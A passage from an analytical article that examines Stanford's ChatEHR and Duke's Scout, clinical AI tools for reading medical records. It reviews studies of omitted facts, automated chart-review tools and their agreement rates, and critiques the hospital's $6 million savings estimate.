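Later research co-authored by Shah suggests that omissions are a bigger problem than made-up facts. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, used an LLM to write questions that a doctor might ask when admitting a patient, along with answers drawn from the patient's earlier notes. After physicians reviewed the results, 508 questions remained. The team tested nine models with five ways of supplying the notes. The best combination included 78% of the facts in the reference answers, and the worst included 28%. But in a sample of 50 questions, the record supported 99.2% of the facts the models gave.

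In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked about past pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas, in a patient who had come in with abdominal pain. It found alcohol-related episodes from December 2020 and May 2022 but omitted two more recent admissions, in June and August 2022, when the patient's levels of a pancreatic enzyme had been normal. Everything in the answer was true, but the omission could have led a doctor towards the wrong diagnosis. Models did worst on questions like this one, where the facts are spread over several visits.

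The study did not test ChatEHR, and the patients in it had unusually long records. Some of the apparent omissions were matters of opinion, because doctors can disagree about what belongs in an answer. When the team compared the models' answers to a subset of the questions with several valid answers and kept the best score, the share of facts found rose by 12 percentage points, though the models still left some out.

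The study is also relevant to ChatEHR's main selling point, giving a model the entire record. Cahoon and colleagues compared filling the context window with the most recent notes against first searching for the passages most relevant to the question. Searching found at least as many facts with 69% fewer tokens. ChatEHR does neither, since it splits long records instead of dropping older notes, so the study didn't directly test its design. But the result suggests that choosing relevant text may help a model more than giving it more text.

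Doctors who read charts themselves also miss things, so a fair test would compare their work with and without the tool. Duke tested Scout this way in a randomized trial across seven specialties. Clinicians finished tasks 37.6% faster with Scout, and their results were more complete and no less accurate. Shah and colleagues report no such comparison for ChatEHR, so it is unclear whether its 2.33 unsupported claims per summary are more or fewer than a hurried doctor would make.

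### Whether users will keep checking

Stanford relies on clinicians to catch the remaining errors. Shah and colleagues worry that users will check less as they get used to AI-written text. They recommend monitoring how often users open the source documents, but give no figures. To confirm that a summary has left nothing out, a doctor would have to do the chart reading that the tool was meant to shorten.

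The team plans to add citations that link each fact to its place in the record, and warnings on especially uncertain answers. Some users who knew consumer chatbots had already expected citations. Neither feature appears in the lab's description of the chat window, last updated in August 2026.

Scout already links each claim in an answer to the note or result behind it, and a manual review of 187 claims found none made up. These links make checking quicker, but someone still has to recognize the mistake. In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge summary found that the model sometimes misread descriptions of drug doses and added them up wrongly. The totals looked plausible, so only reviewers who knew how doctors write such notes could spot the error. Duke caught it before the summary went into clinical use, and Yeh and colleagues report that Scout now has to copy medication information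 word for word and may not calculate doses.

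## ChatEHR's automated chart reviews and the estimate of money saved

Each of ChatEHR's automations runs one fixed prompt on many patients' records. In mid-2026, automated tasks made up 60% of ChatEHR's use and the chat window 40%, according to Shah Lab.

### From two pilots to a routine

Stanford piloted two automations between February and October 2024. In the first, an LLM read a year of notes and summarized each patient's symptoms, medications, scans and reason for referral before a visit to an ear, nose and throat clinic. Three doctors received summaries for 29 patients over six weeks, and two-thirds of the summaries were usable. In the second, an LLM drafted nurses' end-of-shift summaries from the medications, measurements and results recorded during the shift. The team designed the prompt around patients with acute chest pain, and six nurses judged only one in eight drafts usable.

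Shah and colleagues report that the nursing drafts needed significant changes to the prompt and to the data supplied with it. The task may also have been harder, because clinic notes already describe the patient's illness in sentences, while the events of a nurse's shift are scattered across rows of numbers. A summary of the shift is also of little use if it lacks the last hour's readings. Both pilots were small, but the team learned from them that it would have to choose the data separately for each task and refine the prompt with the people who do the work.

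The team now builds every automation in the same series of steps. The best documented is its tool for surgical co-management, in which hospitalists, the doctors who look after patients on the wards, share the care of surgical patients who have other serious illnesses. Hospitalists used to spend about an hour a day searching the surgery schedule for these patients.

The team first established when the answer is needed, which is the day before surgery. It then chose the data: the schedule, the anesthesia team's preoperative note and the medication list. The prompt contains criteria that the hospitalists helped write, such as a history of stroke, heart failure, dementia or long-term steroid use. For the test set, doctors reviewed 232 past cases and agreed on the right answer for each. The team compared several models on these cases and picked OpenAI's o3-mini.

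The result appears inside the EHR as a yes, no or maybe with a short explanation. Hospitalists can mark whether they agree and type a reason if they don't. The team adds this feedback to the automation's test set and reruns the test whenever a supplier updates or retires the model. It also periodically refetches some of the test patients' records, because a change elsewhere in the hospital's software can alter the data without anyone noticing.

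### The seven automations

Stanford had seven automations in use by January 2026. The table gives the lab's list from August, with the benefits it reports.

| Automation | Task | Reported benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Sequoia transfers | Find inpatients who could move to a less intensive unit | Narrows 150 charts to about 30 likely cases |
| Surgical co-management | Find surgical patients who may need a hospitalist | No figure |
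| Surgical site infections | Flag patients whose notes suggest an infection after surgery | 40% less chart review |
| Contact-center referrals | Sort incoming referrals | 17.7% less time; backlog cut from five days to two |
| Inpatient hospice | Find patients who may be suited to end-of-life care | 18–20 hours of review avoided each day |
| Orthopedic referrals | Pull key facts from referral documents | At least 1.7 staff hours saved each day |
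| Billing accounts | Review accounts on hold under a letter of agreement | 10–15 minutes saved per account |

Shah Lab does not explain how it measured these gains. The list has also changed. The January paper credits staff for a tool that prepares organ donor offers and does not mention the contact center.

*ChatEHR automation supports enhanced surveillance of surgical site infections* (Tsering, 2026) describes the infection tool, which reads the notes of patients who have had colorectal surgery and adds possible infections to a report that quality reviewers already use. Stanford planned to extend it to hysterectomies and 26 other procedures. The tool is deliberately over-inclusive, with a target of about one real infection in every ten flags. This rate is acceptable because a trained reviewer checks every flag and missing an infection is worse than reviewing a false alarm, though it would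 be very poor for a tool that interrupts doctors.

### How often clinicians agree, and what they do next

For the surgical tool, Shah and colleagues report 77.9% positive feedback, which they define as a clinician agreeing that a patient may be suitable for a consultation. That figure probably isn't the share of flags that were right. In *Deployment and Evaluation of an EHR-integrated, Large Language Model-Powered Tool to Triage* (2026), Wang, Keyes and colleagues followed the same tool through 6,193 cases. Hospitalists judged 1,077 of them and agreed with the tool 79% of the time. That rate combines 97% agreement on patients the tool had ruled out with 58% agreement (284 of 487 cases) on patients it had flagged.

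Hospitalists agreed with 63% of the tool's "yes" answers but only 23% of its "maybe" answers. They most often rejected a flag because the patient met the written criteria but was not complicated enough to need them. In other cases the patient was having outpatient surgery or belonged to another group of doctors. Improving the criteria and the filtering of the schedule could remove many of these false alarms without a better model.

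Wang and colleagues estimated that the tool caught 94% of suitable patients (its sensitivity), which is probably too high. Hospitalists gave a verdict on 31% of the cases the tool flagged but only 13% of those it ruled out, so suitable patients it missed were less likely to be counted than those it caught. If the cases without a verdict resembled those with one, the tool caught about 86% of suitable patients. The same correction lowers the share of unsuitable patients it wrongly flagged from 26% to about 13%.

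A doctor who reviewed the 19 known misses attributed only two to the model. In seven, the criteria left out a relevant condition, such as active substance use. On the 232 test cases, the tool also missed far fewer suitable patients than hospitalists did in their daily screening, but the team had used those cases to choose the model, which biases the result in the tool's favor. Wang and colleagues left the effects on doctors' time and patients' outcomes to later research.

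The co-management service sees about half of the surgical patients whom clinicians confirm as suitable. For hospice, clinicians gave positive feedback 81% of the time, but only 20% of confirmed patients got a referral to inpatient hospice care. If the 81% refers to flags, about 16 of every 100 flags that clinicians review lead to a referral.

The hospice tool may still be working despite that gap, because clinicians can agree with a flag if they think the patient may become suitable later, and patients and families can decline. But showing whether more patients get hospice care, or get it sooner, would require comparing the referral rate with the rate before the tool. Agreement with flags also doesn't measure how many suitable patients the tool missed.

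### Valuing the automations

Stanford's finance team sorts an automation's benefits into three categories. Cost savings are direct cuts in hospital spending. Time savings are hours that staff no longer spend on manual work. The team calls these "soft" because the hospital still pays the staff, who use the time for something else. Revenue growth is new income, for instance from admitting more patients. The team makes a rough projection when someone proposes an automation, refines it while Stanford introduces the tool, and later replaces assumptions with observed use.

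The hospice tool may save a lot of time but little money. The estimated saving is 6,570 hours a year, or about three full-time jobs. That is 18 hours a day for 600 charts, and it counts as a saving only if staff would otherwise have read all 600 every day. Shah and colleagues found the financial benefit hard to quantify because Stanford has no dedicated hospice unit and could not easily put a price on any beds the tool freed.

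Transfers to the Sequoia unit are much easier to price. Stanford runs this 24-bed unit in Redwood City for patients who need less intensive care. Nerissa Ambers, a health informatics director, told Stanford Medicine that the automation was designed to quickly identify which patients qualify. Each transfer frees a bed at the main hospital for someone sicker.

Shah and colleagues estimate that the tool saves case managers from reading about 120 charts a day, which would take four hours. They value this labor at about $100,000 a year. They estimate that 1,700 transfers a year add $2.4 million to $3.3 million in revenue (the paper misprints the upper figure), or roughly $1,400 to $1,900 per transfer.

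Reviewing 120 charts in four hours works out to two minutes per chart, but Shah Lab gives a range of 5 to 20 minutes. At that pace, the same charts would take 10 to 40 hours a day, and the labor savings would be $250,000 to $1 million. Perhaps case managers can rule out most patients quickly and need the longer time only for plausible candidates. Even $1 million is well below the revenue estimate.

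The revenue estimate depends on how many of the 1,700 transfers would have happened without the automation. Case managers were already finding eligible patients by hand, so the estimate should count only the gains from extra transfers or from moving patients sooner. If patients stay about five days on average, 1,700 of them fill all 24 beds in the unit, and better screening can't add any more. The hospital also gains revenue from a freed bed only if a sicker patient is waiting for it.

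Stanford was considering a similar automation for transfers to its community hospital, with an estimated benefit of $2.3 million to $3.2 million a year. Only about $75,000 of that is labor savings. Shah and colleagues describe the gain as five beds a day, "equivalent to" 5,220 to 7,330 bed days a year. But five beds provide only 1,825 bed days a year, so they probably mean five transfers a day, each freeing a bed for three or four days.

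### The $6 million and the chat window's share

Shah and colleagues estimate savings of $6 million in the first year of use, not counting the value of better care. The Sequoia revenue and their $2.2 million estimate for the chat window add up to between $4.6 million and $5.5 million. If the $6 million includes both, most of it is new income or the notional value of doctors' time, and little is money the hospital has stopped spending.

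The chat window's figure comes from a short calculation. About 100 people use it each day and ask about three questions each. Shah and colleagues assume that each question saves 10 minutes of searching the chart:

100 users × 3 queries × 10 minutes = 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours a day

50 hours × $120 an hour × 365 days = $2.19 million a year

The $120 is the median hourly pay of a California physician. But only 424 of the 815 clinicians who tried the chat window in its first three months were staff physicians. The others were residents, fellows and advanced practice providers, who usually earn less.

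Counting 365 days is reasonable, even though most doctors don't work every day, because the calculation's figure of 300 a day is close to the average in the logs with weekends included. ChatEHR gave 23,633 answers in the 84 days from 9 September to 1 December 2025, an average of 281 a day.

The estimate depends far more on the 10 minutes assumed to be saved per query, which Shah and colleagues did not measure. If each query saves three minutes instead, the saving falls to 15 hours a day, or about $0.66 million a year. Use has grown since then, and if it has doubled, as the lab's session counts suggest, saving three minutes per query would now be worth about $1.3 million a year.

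The model costs about $1,500 a month, or 16 cents per query. If time is valued at $120 an hour, a query covers that cost by saving five seconds. Staff are the larger expense, but Shah and his colleagues mention staff time without estimating its cost. ChatEHR took about a year and a half to develop, and the paper's acknowledgments include 110 people besides its authors.

The hospital also gains from a doctor's saved time only if the doctor can use it. Even if each query saves 10 minutes, each user gets back half an hour a day in three separate pieces. If each query saves three minutes, the total is nine minutes a day, which is not enough to see another patient. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that saved minutes often come in fragments too short for other tasks. In Shah's terms, the $2.2 million measures efficiency, and the hospital would need higher productivity to realize those savings.

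### Measured time savings

The best check on the 10 minutes comes from Duke's trial of Scout. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues had 20 clinicians and other staff complete ten cases each, five with Scout and five with only the EHR. The typical time was 9.67 minutes without Scout and 6.03 minutes with it, including the wait for answers. Scout therefore saved about 3.6 minutes on a whole task, which might take several queries. Even without Scout, the whole task typically took less than 10 minutes.

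Gao and colleagues argue that the trial may understate the benefit because they chose tasks that people could finish in 5 to 15 minutes. Staff at Duke also used Scout for long registry forms and to check eligibility for clinical trials, where the savings could be much larger. Some ChatEHR queries may also save half an hour, but three-quarters of its sessions were a single question and answer, and many of those were probably quick lookups.

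Michael Pfeffer, Stanford's chief information officer, gave a more favorable figure at a VentureBeat event during the ChatEHR pilot. He said emergency physicians had spent 40% less time reviewing charts during critical handoffs, when one team passes a patient to another. VentureBeat did not report how many doctors took part, how they were timed or what the comparison was. The figure is close to Duke's 37.6% and may well be right, but a 40% cut saves 10 minutes only if the review used to take 25.

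Another Stanford project found that doctors' own impressions of how much time they save are unreliable. From August to October 2025, software called MedAgentBrief emailed 11 hospitalists at the Sequoia unit an AI-written draft of each patient's discharge summary every morning. Discharge summaries describe the hospital stay for the patient's other doctors. The hospitalists used the software's text in 57% of 384 discharges.

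The doctors believed they were saving more than 10 minutes per discharge summary, but EHR logs showed a saving of three minutes at best, according to Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026). Of the seven doctors with earlier data for comparison, five became faster and two slower. The largest drop in a doctor's median time, from 10.7 to 7.8 minutes, was not statistically significant. The researchers think checking a draft felt like less work than writing one.

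The doctors' average burnout score did fall, from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. But like the surveys on drafted replies to patients, the pilot had no control group, and its scores came from even fewer people. Stanford kept using the tool for another six months and switched it off in April 2026, before its EHR supplier introduced a similar one. A hospital that builds its own software may have only a short time to recover the cost.

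### Benefits without a price

Shah and colleagues leave the effect on patients out of all these estimates. Their example of an omitted effect is the lymph node biopsy for which ChatEHR found an earlier diagnosis from another hospital. They call the value of such care "near impossible to quantify".

The estimates also leave out any harm from a summary that misleads a doctor, so they could be too high or too low. A single testimonial doesn't show how often ChatEHR changes a diagnosis, but the biopsy shows how crude the calculation is. At 10 minutes per query and $120 an hour, a question that leads to the right cancer diagnosis counts as $20 saved, the same as one that finds last week's potassium level.
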